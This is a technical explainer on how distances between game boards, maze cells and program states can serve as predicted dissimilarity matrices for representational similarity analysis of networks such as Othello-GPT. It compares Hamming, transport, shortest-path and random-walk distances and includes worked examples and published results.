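# Distances between states in games, gridworlds and programs as predicted dissimilarity matrices

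## How a distance between states becomes a prediction about activations

A neural network that has learned to continue lists of game moves may represent the resulting board in its activations, the lists of values that each layer computes for an input and passes to the next layer. To look for this representation, a researcher can use the rules to work out how far apart each pair of boards is, measure how far apart the activations are for the same pairs, and check whether the two sets of distances rise and fall together. The table of distances from the rules is the predicted dissimilarity matrix, and the table from the network is the activation dissimilarity matrix. Comparing the two tables is called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

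The same procedure works for a maze, or for a computer program partway through a run, but the distance between two states can be defined in several ways. Researchers can count the squares on which two boards differ, count the moves that lead from one to the other, compare the moves that are legal on each, compare everything that could happen afterwards, or (especially for programs) compare the records of how each state came about. No published study appears to have tested all five distances against the same network, so comparing them has to rest partly on published measurements and partly on calculation from the rules.

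### States and the moves between them

A state is everything about a game, maze or program that determines what can happen next. A simple example is a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent stands on one of them and moves one position left or right at each step, but moving left is illegal at 1 and moving right is illegal at 5. The state is the agent's position. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses worlds of this kind, which it calls lattices, alongside Othello to test what sequence models learn.

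The transition graph has a node for each state and an arrow for each single move. For the line, it has five nodes and eight arrows, one in each direction between neighbours.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents such a world as a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of moves, a starting state, and a function δ that takes a state and a move and returns the next state. An illegal move leads to a reject state with no way out. On the line, δ(2, left) = 1 and δ(1, left) = reject. "Deterministic" means that a given move from a given state always has the same result.

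Different histories can end in the same state. An agent at position 3 returns there whether it goes right and then left or left and then right. The rules also determine which details belong to the state. The 2024 paper, for example, uses a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. Nothing in that game depends on the colour of a disc, so the state is only the number of discs in each column, and two grids with different colour patterns can be the same state.

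### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is played by two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line (along a row, column or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the discs trapped this way, in every direction. Discs never change squares once placed. A player must move if they can flip at least one disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. When neither side can move, the player with more discs showing their colour wins. The handbook chapter *Rules and notation* letters the columns a to h from left to right and numbers the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom,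 unlike in chess, where row 1 is at the bottom.

The state in Othello is the arrangement of discs together with the player whose turn it is. The discs alone are not enough because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. In the opening position, Black, who moves first, may play c4, d3, e6 or f5. If White were to move from the same position, the legal squares would be c5, d6, e3 and f4. The number of discs usually indicates whose turn it is, but a forfeited turn breaks that pattern.

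Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on games written as lists of squares. Its vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc; the four centre squares are already filled when the game starts. The network has eight layers and computes 512 numbers at each layer for each move in the list. It never receives a picture of the board, the colours of the discs or the rules. The researchers trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves and a second version on championship games, of which they had collected about 140,000. The main version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

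Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on where the discs are and whose turn it is, so a network that reliably produces legal moves probably represents something about the board. A short program can compute the true board from the same list of moves the network receives, so researchers can compare the activations with the exact board.

### Five boards

The start of the game and the four boards that Black's first move can produce make a set small enough to check by hand.

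| Board | Black discs | White discs | Disc that Black flipped | To move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | e4, d5 | d4, e5 | none | Black |
| After d3 | d3, d4, e4, d5 | e5 | d4 | White |
| After c4 | c4, d4, e4, d5 | e5 | d4 | White |
| After f5 | e4, d5, e5, f5 | d4 | e5 | White |
| After e6 | e4, d5, e5, e6 | d4 | e5 | White |

The move labels need translating before these boards can be run through the published network, because Li and colleagues list the openings as C5, D6, E3 and F4, the mirror image of the federation's set. Reflecting the board doesn't change the distances between positions. Othello-GPT also has no symbol for the start of the game, so it produces activations only after at least one move. The predicted matrix therefore has a row for the starting board, but the activation matrix has rows only for the other four.

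### The procedure, step by step

The researcher first chooses the states. With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four boards give 6 pairs and a hundred give 4,950.

For each state, the researcher then feeds the network a list of moves that leads there and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last move. If several lists lead to the same state, the researcher has to pick one or average their activations. Any distance between states is zero for two such lists, but the network's activations may well differ between them.

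Each entry in the activation matrix is the distance between the activations for two states. One option is Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Another is 1 minus the correlation between the two states' activations, which is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfect opposites, according to an explainer from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. Either way, the matrix is symmetric, with the same states along both sides and zeros on the diagonal.

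The predicted matrix has the same shape and order of states as the matrix measured from activations, but its entries come from a hypothesis. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes this step for brain research. A scientist who thinks that a brain region groups certain stimuli by a shared meaning can express this by assigning small distances between those stimuli. For a game, the hypothesis is a distance between states, calculated from the game's rules.

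The last step is to correlate the entries above the diagonal of one matrix with the matching entries of the other. We leave out the rest because the entries below the diagonal are duplicates and the diagonal entries are zero in both matrices under any hypothesis.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has only two units, with activations of (0, 0) for the board after d3, (0, 3) after c4, (4, 0) after f5 and (4, 3) after e6. The four boards then lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides 3 and 4 and diagonal 5.

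Three simple hypotheses each sort the boards into two groups and predict distance 0 within a group and 1 between groups. The first groups the boards by which white disc Black flipped (d4 or e5). The second groups them by which older black disc was on the other side of the flipped disc (d5 for d3 and f5, e4 for c4 and e6). The third groups them by whether the new disc, the flipped disc and the older disc lay in a column (d3, e6) or a row (c4, f5).

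| Pair of boards | Activation distance | By flipped disc | By closing disc | By direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3, c4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d3, f5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d3, e6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c4, f5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c4, e6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f5, e6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with activation distance | | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |

The activations are the same throughout, and the score runs from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the hypothesis. (Six pairs are far too few for a real test, and ordinary correlation is only one of several ways to score a match.)

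*Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) uses a matrix this simple. It gives two words distance 0 if they share a part of speech and 1 if they do not, then correlates that matrix with distances between the vectors that language models store for the words. Papadimitriou and Prince did not expect high correlations, since a high one would imply that the vectors encode little besides that one relation. They recommend comparing these correlations across hypotheses or stages of training. The advice seems right for games too, since a network that tracks the board presumably tracks other things as well.

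### Where the method came from

*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the procedure for neuroscience, as a way to test computational models against recordings of brain activity. Nobody knows which units in a model correspond to which neurons or voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) in a recording, but comparing distances doesn't require matching them. The paper demonstrated the procedure with matrices from brain scans of people looking at objects and from models of widely varying complexity.

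The toy rectangle shows why this works. Swapping the two units or rotating the rectangle by any angle leaves every number in the activation column unchanged. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes each activity pattern as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the matrix as a record of which distinctions the code preserves and which it loses. Comparing distances also lets us compare a game board with a network, even though the board has no units to match with the network's.

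Games and programs are in some ways easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist's predicted matrix often comes from people's judgments of similarity or from an approximate model of vision. With Othello, a researcher can use the rules to compute exact distances between any number of boards, and can read a network's activations without measurement noise. If two hypotheses predict nearly the same distances, the researcher can find boards where their predictions differ. A hypothesis can still be wrong even though its distances are exact.

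RSA also differs from the more common tool for this job, the linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained to read some property of the state from activations. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that a classifier can separate two classes under many different arrangements of the points. In the rectangle, a linear probe could read the flipped disc from the first unit and the closing disc from the second, both without error, although the closing-disc hypothesis scored zero in the table. So a low RSA score does not show that the information is missing, because it may be present along a direction that contributes too little to the overall distances. A linear probe for the direction of the trap would fail, because no straight line divides d3 and e6 from c4 and f5.

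*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, a later methods paper, describes the full distance matrix as capturing the information available to any linear decoder. The single correlation at the end of RSA keeps much less of this information because it measures only how well the matrix agrees with one hypothesis.

### What counts as a distance

In mathematics, a distance d is a metric only if it meets four conditions. It is never negative, it is zero only between a state and itself, and it is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so going through a third state is never shorter than going directly.

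A pseudometric meets every condition of a metric except the last, so two different states may be at distance zero. The flipped-disc hypothesis defines a pseudometric because it puts the boards after d3 and c4 at distance zero even though their discs differ. The resulting prediction is quite strong, since the network's activations for the two boards should coincide, or at least lie closer together than those for other pairs.

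A one-way distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back. In Othello, Black can get from the starting board to the board after d3 in one move, but no sequence of moves leads back because discs never leave the board. RSA normally uses a symmetric matrix, so a researcher with a one-way distance must first decide how to combine the two directions.

RSA does not need a true metric for either the states or the activations. The popular choice, 1 minus correlation, is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. If pattern B correlates at 0.71 with both A and C, and A and C do not correlate with each other, the distances from A to B and from B to C are 0.29 each. They add up to 0.58, but the distance from A to C is 1. "Dissimilarity" is therefore a safer word than "distance" for the entries in the matrices.

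### How far apart are these boards?

One reasonable way to measure the distance between the Othello boards after d3 and after c4 is to compare them square by square. This requires choosing whether to code each disc by its color or by whether it belongs to the player to move. The choice matters once the starting board is included, because Black is to move there and White is to move on the four boards that can follow. The disc on e4 is black on all five boards, but it changes from "mine" to "yours" after the first move. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard probes gave different results for these two codings.

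One way to measure the distance between two boards is to count the moves between them. The result depends on whether moves can also be counted backwards, because Black can reach either board from the start but no sequence of moves leads from one to the other.

A third person might compare boards only by the moves White can make now, so that two boards with the same legal moves are close even if their discs are arranged differently. There is some evidence that networks tend to do this too. In their 2025 experiments, Vafa and colleagues adapted trained models to small new tasks and found that, for lattices and Othello, the models generalised more according to the set of legal next moves than according to the full state.

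A distance that compares legal moves only a limited number of turns ahead can miss large differences between states. In the Connect-4 variant with a thousand rows, almost every state allows a move in any of the seven columns, so two very different grids can have the same legal moves for hundreds of turns, until one of them fills a column. A distance that covered the whole future of the game would distinguish them, but it would require much more computation.

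A distance could also compare the histories that led to two states. Othello-GPT receives only moves, not boards, so two games that reach the same position through different sequences of moves are different inputs, and a researcher might expect their activations to reflect that difference. For a program, the record of steps taken may be the most natural thing to compare.

An experienced player might set every distance among the four openings to zero, because they are all the same position in different orientations. For example, reflecting the board after d3 across the diagonal from a1 to h8 gives the board after c4, and rotating the board after d3 by half a turn gives the board after e6. The rules of Othello are consistent with each of these answers.

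## Counting the squares that differ

The Hamming distance between two lists of equal length is the number of positions where their entries differ. It is named after Hamming, whose *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) dealt with large computing machines that had to perform very many operations without a single error in the result.

An Othello board is a list of 64 entries, each of them black, white or empty. If x and y are two boards and xₛ is the label on square s of board x, the distance is

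d(x, y) = the number of squares s for which xₛ ≠ yₛ.

The number of squares that differ is a metric on boards. The triangle inequality holds because, if x and z differ on some square, any board y must differ from at least one of them there. The count is only a pseudometric on states, because two states can have the same board but differ in whose turn it is.

The same definition works for a maze or a program, but it is less useful there. Suppose the state of a maze is a list of cells, one holding the agent and the rest empty. Any two different positions of the agent then differ in two cells, whether they are one step apart or at opposite ends of the maze. Every off-diagonal entry of the predicted matrix is therefore 2, and correlation with a constant is undefined. Writing the state as a row and a column number is only slightly better, since the distances are then 1 or 2. Similarly, if a counter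 in a program goes from 3 to 4 or from 3 to 4,000, the distance is 1 either way. Hamming distance suits Othello because the board has many squares and each has only a few possible labels, with no natural order.

### The five boards, in two codings

The table gives the distances for the start of the game and the four boards that can follow it, first with discs labelled black or white, then with discs labelled "mine" or "yours" for the player to move. The distances are calculated from the rules, not measured in a network.

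| Pair | Squares that differ, black/white | Distance | Squares that differ, mine/yours | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, after d3 | d3, d4 | 2 | d3, e4, d5, e5 | 4 |
| After d3, after c4 | c4, d3 | 2 | c4, d3 | 2 |
| After f5, after e6 | e6, f5 | 2 | e6, f5 | 2 |
| After d3, after f5 | d3, d4, e5, f5 | 4 | d3, d4, e5, f5 | 4 |

The start is equally far from all four openings in each coding, and the three pairs of openings missing from the table are also at distance 4. So among the four openings, Hamming distance gives the same prediction as the hypothesis that grouped boards by flipped disc, and has the same correlation of 0.87 with the invented activations.

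Player-relative coding changes the count only for pairs of positions in which different players are to move, which here are the pairs that include the start. White is to move after each of the four openings, so "mine" always means white there and the counts between them stay the same. When Black plays d3, the discs on e4, d5 and e5 keep their colours but swap labels. The disc on d4 flips from white to black but remains "yours", because the player to move changes from Black to White.

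The same reasoning gives a formula for any move. If the board holds n discs and the move flips f of them, the black/white distance between the boards before and after is 1 + f. The player-relative distance is 1 + n − f if the turn passes to the other player.

The two codings therefore give very different distances in the middle of a game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) collected 1,000 moves from random Othello games that each flipped exactly one disc. Besides the placed and flipped discs, the board held 25 discs on average, about 12 of them the mover's and 13 the opponent's. Across such a move, the black/white distance is 2 and the player-relative distance averages 26.

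As a result, a board can be closer to the position two moves later than to the next one. If White answers d3 with c3, the disc on d4 turns white again. The board then differs from the start only on c3 and d3, and Black is again to move, so the player-relative distance is 2, compared with 4 after the first move alone. The activations of a network that uses this coding should jump back and forth from move to move but change more slowly between every second move.

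When a player moves twice in a row because the opponent forfeited a turn, the labels don't swap and both codings give 1 + f. The move lists in these datasets don't mark forfeits, so Cao and colleagues replay each game to find out whose turn it is instead of relying on whether the move number is odd or even.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses the second, player-relative coding for both Othello and chess models, because earlier linear probes had worked for "mine" and "yours" and failed for white and black. This coding also fits the rules of Othello. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, and player-relative coding puts the two states at distance zero. Black/white coding puts the starting discs with Black to move at distance zero from the same discs with White to move, although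 the two states share no legal moves. A researcher can keep the result from depending on this choice by using only boards with the same player to move.

### What the count assumes about a network

Hamming distance is a claim about how a network stores a board. Suppose that the activation vector is a sum of one vector for each square, chosen according to the label on that square, plus a constant:

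h(x) = b + v(1, x₁) + v(2, x₂) + … + v(64, x₆₄).

Several probe studies of Othello-GPT fit this picture. For two boards x and y, write δₛ = v(s, xₛ) − v(s, yₛ) for the difference that square s contributes. It is zero wherever the boards agree. The squared Euclidean distance between the activations is then

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = Σₛ ‖δₛ‖² + 2 Σₛ﹤ₜ δₛ · δₜ.

The first sum has one term for each square that differs. The second has one for each pair of squares that differ, and it vanishes if differences on different squares are orthogonal. If the differences also all have the same length ℓ, what remains is

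‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = ℓ² × d(x, y).

So the ordinary distance is proportional to the square root of the Hamming distance. Boards that differ on four squares should be 1.41 times as far apart as boards that differ on two, not twice as far. This affects an ordinary correlation but not a comparison of ranks.

Equal length requires black, white and empty to be equally far from one another on each square, and it requires that distance to be the same on all 64 squares.

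Random directions in a high-dimensional space, on the other hand, are nearly orthogonal. In 512 dimensions, the size of Othello-GPT's activations, Cao and colleagues put the typical cosine between two random directions at about 0.035, where 0 is exactly orthogonal. A network that gave each combination of square and label its own random vector would therefore come close to Hamming distance.

An appendix to *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* derives the expected distance for random codes of this kind. If each unit weights each feature independently, the expected squared distance is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the weights times the sum of squared feature differences. The second is the squared mean weight times the squared difference between the two states' feature totals. An Othello board can be written as 192 yes-or-no features, three per square. Every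 board has exactly 64 "yes" features, so the second term is zero. Each square that differs changes two features, so the expected squared distance is twice the variance times the number of squares that differ (the Hamming distance).

A good score for Hamming distance would therefore be evidence that the contents of the board shape the activations, but not that the network had learned how the squares are related, since random vectors that contain no information about rows or diagonals predict the same thing.

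### Unequal squares and similar neighbours

If the differences are orthogonal but their lengths vary, the squared distance is a weighted count, in which each differing square adds its own ‖δₛ‖² instead of 1. The difference might be longer for corner squares, for example, whose discs no later move can flip. A square's weight can also depend on which two labels it has on the two boards. Sixty squares have three possible pairs of labels, and the four centre squares, which are never empty, have one, for a total of 184 weights. Because the contributions add up, a researcher could estimate the weights by regression on one set of boards and test them on another. The second set is needed because a regression with so many weights could fit the first set well even if the weighted count were wrong.

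Cross terms appear when the differences on two squares are not orthogonal. For example, the board after d3 has a black disc on d3 and c4 empty, while the board after c4 has the reverse. Suppose adding a black disc to either square shifts the activations by a vector of length ℓ, and the two vectors have cosine similarity ρ. The boards' activations differ by one vector minus the other, so their squared distance is 2ℓ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 this is half of what Hamming distance predicts.

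If one board has black discs on both squares and the other has neither, the vectors add and the squared distance is instead 2ℓ²(1 + ρ). Similar vectors for neighbouring squares therefore reduce the distance between boards that differ by a disc shifted by one square, and increase it between boards where a whole cluster of squares differs in the same way.

*Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) gives a formula that covers all these cases. Let M be a table with one row per board and one column per feature, and let Ω hold, for each pair of features, the average product of their weights across the network's units. Then G = MΩMᵀ contains the scaled inner product of the activations for every pair of boards, and the squared distance between boards i and j is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ. If Ω is a multiple of the identity matrix, this distance is proportional to Hamming distance. Unequal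 entries on the diagonal of Ω give a weighted count, and entries off the diagonal give the cross terms.

Some evidence suggests that neighbouring squares have similar vectors in Othello-GPT. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that learns one vector per square and one per label. For a typical square, roughly 60% of the nearest vectors belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The row and column gaps between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, the gaps still explained 24%, so part of the pattern comes from the probe and from the boards that occur in play.

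Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, found the same overlap when editing activations. An edit meant to flip the disc on A1 from white to black also flipped the one on B2, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Baldwin could not tell whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them. A probe may read from different directions than the network writes to, so neither result gives the size of the cross terms in the activation matrix. I suspect they are large enough to matter for boards that differ on only a few adjacent squares.

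### Costs for occupancy, colour and piece value

Plain Hamming distance counts a missing disc the same as one of the wrong colour. A simple variant adds α for each square that is empty on one board and occupied on the other, and β for each square that is black on one and white on the other. With black/white coding, the starting board is α + β from the board after any opening move, the boards after d3 and c4 are 2α apart, and the boards after d3 and f5 are 2α + 2β apart. The first two distances are both 2 under plain Hamming distance, but they differ here whenever α and β are unequal.

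Some ways of coding a board fix α and β implicitly. If an empty square is coded as the zero vector and black and white discs as orthogonal vectors of equal length, the squared distance gives β = 2α. If black is coded as +1, white as −1 and empty as 0, it gives β = 4α. This violates the triangle inequality, because the distance from black to white is 4α, while the distances from black to empty and from empty to white add up to only 2α.

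In Lee and colleagues' probe, the label vectors vary mainly along two axes, one separating empty from occupied and the other separating "mine" from "yours". If empty is at (0, 0), "mine" at (a, b) and "yours" at (a, −b), then the squared distance is α = a² + b² between empty and either occupied label, and β = 4b² between "mine" and "yours". These are equal only if a² = 3b², and nothing in the rules of Othello makes that likely.

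For chess, an obvious set of weights is the conventional value of the pieces: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. If Black's pieces count as negative, each square adds the absolute difference between its two values to the distance. Awkwardly, replacing a knight with a bishop then adds nothing, and the king needs a made-up value. Moving a queen one square adds 18, 9 for the square it left and 9 for the square it reached, while moving a pawn one square adds only 2. The weights seem reasonable when a piece is missing but rather poor when it has moved.

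### Moving the pieces instead

Moved pieces cause trouble even without weights. The textbook section *Error-correcting codes* points out that swapping two adjacent bits counts as two differences, although one might think of it as a single operation. In chess, a rook move gives a distance of 2 whether the rook slides one square or crosses the board.

Transport distance, also called earth mover's distance, increases with how far things have to move. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) uses it to compare players. For each type of piece, it takes a heatmap of where that piece tends to stand in each player's games and finds the least work needed to reshape one player's heatmap into the other's. It then adds up the results.

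To compare two single boards, the researcher matches each piece on one board with a piece of the same type and colour on the other so that the total distance moved is as small as possible. Each piece with no partner must add a fixed penalty to the total. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such assignment problems, finds the best matching. Evans and Turrini (2019) use it in *Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees* to pair up the continuations of two chess positions.

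The four Othello openings each have four black discs and one white disc, so every disc in one opening can be paired with a disc of the same color in another. If a step to any of the eight surrounding squares counts as a distance of 1, the distances between the openings are as follows.

| Pairs of boards | Hamming distance | Transport distance | Invented activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 and c4; f5 and e6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
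| d3 and f5; c4 and e6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| d3 and e6; c4 and f5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Transport distance can differ between pairs of states that have the same Hamming distance, and its correlation with the invented activations is 0.96, compared with 0.87 for Hamming distance. Because the activations are invented, this shows only that switching to transport distance can change the score. Transport distance is a strange choice for Othello, where discs never move. It might still fit a network in which neighbouring squares have similar vectors, because shifting a disc one square over would then make only a small difference to the activations too.

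### Where the count misleads

Two boards can be a small distance apart even when the players' legal moves are completely different. After d3, White's only disc is on e5, and White's three legal moves (c3, e3 and c5) each trap a black disc against it. If e5 were black, White would have no legal move, although only one square would differ. Normal play can't produce that board, but the example shows how little the count reflects which moves are legal. Evans and Turrini avoid comparing the appearance of chess boards for a related reason. They expect similar strategies to share sequences of moves but not necessarily to produce similar positions.

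A large distance can also come from a single move. A disc placed in a corner of an Othello board can flip up to six discs in each of three directions, which would change 19 squares, including the corner. The number varies less in chess, where an ordinary move or capture changes two squares, an en passant capture changes three, and castling changes four.

Hamming distance also depends on the number of discs on the board. Two Othello boards with 10 and 40 discs differ on at least 30 squares wherever the discs are, so a network that represented only the move number would match Hamming distance fairly well on boards from all stages of a game. Cao and colleagues considered move number the strongest nuisance variable in their data and took equal numbers of moves from each of 25 points in the game. A test of Hamming distance similarly needs to account for move number when boards are chosen.

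In chess, the arrangement of pieces on the squares is only part of the state. Under FIDE's *Laws of Chess*, two positions are the same only if the same player is to move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and the possible moves of all the pieces are the same. Suppose a game opens with both players advancing the king's pawn two squares. If both kings then step forward and step back, every piece stands where it did before the kings moved, and White is again to move. The Hamming distance between the two positions is zero, but both sides have lost the right to castle. The distance also doesn't count the right to capture en passant, which lasts for only one move.

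The obvious fix is to add entries to the list for the side to move, the four castling rights and any en passant capture. The chess network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) receives castling and en passant information separately from the pieces, with the board turned to match the side to move. Swapping the colours is enough in Othello, but chess also requires turning the board because the two sides' pawns move in opposite directions. The researcher must still decide how many squares a castling right should count for, since the rules of chess don't determine this.

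Comparing written descriptions of positions does not solve this. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) measures errors partly by the Levenshtein distance between positions written in FEN, the standard text notation for chess positions. Levenshtein distance is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. FEN records castling and en passant rights, but it writes a run of empty squares as one digit, so an empty row is "8" and a row with one white pawn on the fifth square is "4P3". Advancing a pawn from e2 to e4 at the start of the game changes two squares but takes four edits in the part of the string that describes the pieces.

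## Counting the moves between states

The shortest-path distance d(x, y) is the smallest number of legal moves that leads from state x to state y, or infinity if y can't be reached from x. Unlike Hamming distance, which puts every pair of positions in a maze 2 apart, it reflects how far the agent would have to walk. It always obeys the triangle inequality, because a route from x to y followed by a route from y to z is a route from x to z. If the agent can reverse every move and reach every state, the distance is also symmetric and finite, which makes it a metric. Mazes usually meet these conditions, unlike most board games.

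### A maze with twelve cells

Suppose an agent moves up, down, left or right in a maze with three rows of four cells, lettered A to L. A wall separates the left two columns from the right two in the top two rows, so the agent can cross only between J and K in the bottom row. The table shows the layout and each cell's path distance from B.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
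| Top row | A: 1 | B: 0 | C: 5 | D: 6 |
| Middle row | E: 2 | F: 1 | G: 4 | H: 5 |
| Bottom row | I: 3 | J: 2 | K: 3 | L: 4 |

Breadth-first search produces these numbers. It assigns 0 to the starting cell and 1 to every cell one move away (A and F). It then assigns 2 to every unlabelled cell one move from those (E and J), and continues with I and K (3), G and L (4), C and H (5), and D (6). The first label a cell receives is the correct one, because a shorter route would have reached the cell in an earlier round. Running the search once from each of the twelve cells fills the matrix of 66 pairs.

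Straight-line distance ignores the wall, and so does city-block distance, which adds the number of rows and the number of columns between two cells.

| Pair | Straight-line | City-block | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B, D | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B, K | 2.24 | 3 | 3 |

City-block and path distance agree on 50 of the 66 pairs. They differ only when the two cells lie on opposite sides of the wall and both are in the top two rows. Across all pairs, path distance correlates at 0.70 with city-block distance and at 0.74 with straight-line distance. So if a network stored only the agent's coordinates, with activation distances proportional to straight-line distance, the path hypothesis would still score 0.74. A better test uses pairs on which the hypotheses disagree. For example, B and C are as close on the map as J and K, but B and C are five moves apart,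 while J and K are one move apart.

### Random walks, diffusion and successor distances

Path distance depends only on the shortest route. Widening the door between two rooms may leave many distances unchanged, although an agent moving at random would pass through it much more often. Distances based on random walks also reflect the number of routes.

If the agent chooses one of the four directions at random at each step, and stays where it is when a wall or the edge of the maze is in the way, then Pᵗ(x, y) is the probability that an agent starting at x is at y after t steps. From B, the agent stays put with probability 1/2 and moves to A or F with probability 1/4 each. It cannot reach C in the first four steps, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being there after the fifth. The path distance from x to y is the smallest t for which Pᵗ(x, y) is above zero.

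Diffusion distance compares where two walks are likely to be after the same number of steps:

Dₜ(x, y)² = Σ_z (Pᵗ(x, z) − Pᵗ(y, z))² / π(z).

Here π(z) is the long-run share of time the walk spends at z, which is 1/12 for every cell of this maze. Two cells are close if the agent's position after t steps gives little information about which of the two it started from.

The successor representation adds up all the future steps instead of choosing one:

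M(x, y) = P(x, y) + γP²(x, y) + γ²P³(x, y) + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later visits less weight, so M(x, y) is the expected discounted number of visits to y. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) describes M as a type of temporal distance, although larger values mean that states are closer. Comparing the rows of M for two states gives a dissimilarity, as diffusion distance does with the rows of Pᵗ.

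Another way uses a result from Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*. They divide the discounted visits to y from x by the discounted visits to y from y itself, counting the starting moment as a visit. The ratio equals the average of γᵀ, where T is the time at which a walk from x first arrives at y. Taking the logarithm of this average and dividing by log γ gives a one-way distance measured in moves. It follows from the formula that this distance approaches the shortest path as γ approaches 0, and the average arrival time of a random walker as γ approaches 1. (None of these distances uses rewards, unlike the bisimulation metrics of reinforcement learning.)

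Kong and colleagues also show what the choice of t does. They study the score

G(x, y, t) = log(Pᵗ(x, y) / π(y)),

which is high when a walk from x is more likely than usual to be at y after t steps. For short times they let the steps shrink until the walk becomes a continuous diffusion with speed α. Then −4αtG approaches the square of the path distance as t approaches 0. A point just behind a wall therefore scores lower than a point that is farther away on the map but easier to reach.

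This formula does not hold on a fixed grid. For a walk that moves at random times, the probability of covering ℓ moves in a short time t is roughly proportional to tˡ, so its logarithm varies with the number of moves rather than its square. Shorter paths are still more probable at small enough t, so a comparison of ranks would give the same result in both cases.

For long times, they write the score as

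G(x, y, t) = log(1 + Σⱼ λⱼᵗ ψⱼ(x) ψⱼ(y)).

Each ψⱼ is a pattern over the cells, such as "high on the left, low on the right", and each step multiplies that pattern by λⱼ. Patterns with small λⱼ soon disappear. The pattern that lasts longest usually contrasts regions with few connections between them.

In the twelve-cell maze, the agent rarely crosses between J and K. A bound in the paper relates the slowest factor to the flow through the door, and here that factor is at least 11/12. In one of the two rooms, closed off by itself, it would be 3/4. After ten steps, the contrast between rooms keeps at least 42% of its strength, while the slowest contrast within a closed room keeps about 6%. The agent's position then still depends on which room it started in, but hardly on which corner. Much later, the dependence on the room fades too, and every score goes to zero.

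Random-walk distance recovers path distance at short horizons and connectivity between regions at long ones. A walk needs about four times as many steps to spread twice as far, so its range grows slowly. Each value of t or γ therefore gives a different hypothesis, and a researcher who tries many values should choose among them on different states from the ones used for the final score.

### Measurements in mazes

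Kong and colleagues tested the pattern in a trained network. They recorded a random walk of four million steps through a maze and trained the network to distinguish pairs of positions that occurred τ steps apart from pairs drawn independently. The network received no distances or routes. It took the horizon τ as an input, so each position had a different embedding (a list of numbers representing it) at each horizon. The researchers computed the rank correlation between embedding distance and path distance, separately for pairs at most eight steps apart and for pairs farther apart.

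| Horizon τ | Near pairs | Far pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

At a horizon of one step, the embeddings order nearby positions almost perfectly but do not usefully order distant ones. A single correlation over all pairs would not have revealed this difference. However, the training objective directly targets random-walk statistics, so the result does not show that a network trained to predict moves would arrange its activations the same way.

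Lawson and colleagues compared four training objectives for networks that steer simulated robots through mazes. The training data contained only short trajectories, spanning at most four maze cells, so a network had to combine several of them to relate distant places. For each objective, they took 10,000 pairs of a state and a goal, measured the similarity between the network's prediction from the state and its representation of the goal, and correlated this similarity with the length of the shortest path through the maze. They repeated this for four training runs on each of four datasets.

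| What the network learned to do | Average correlation | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict representations at random distances into the future (BYOL-γ) | 0.66 | 39% |
| Approximate the successor representation step by step (TD-SR) | 0.53 | 36% |
| Separate future states from random ones (contrastive learning) | 0.32 | 31% |
| Predict the representation one step ahead (BYOL) | 0.27 | 26% |

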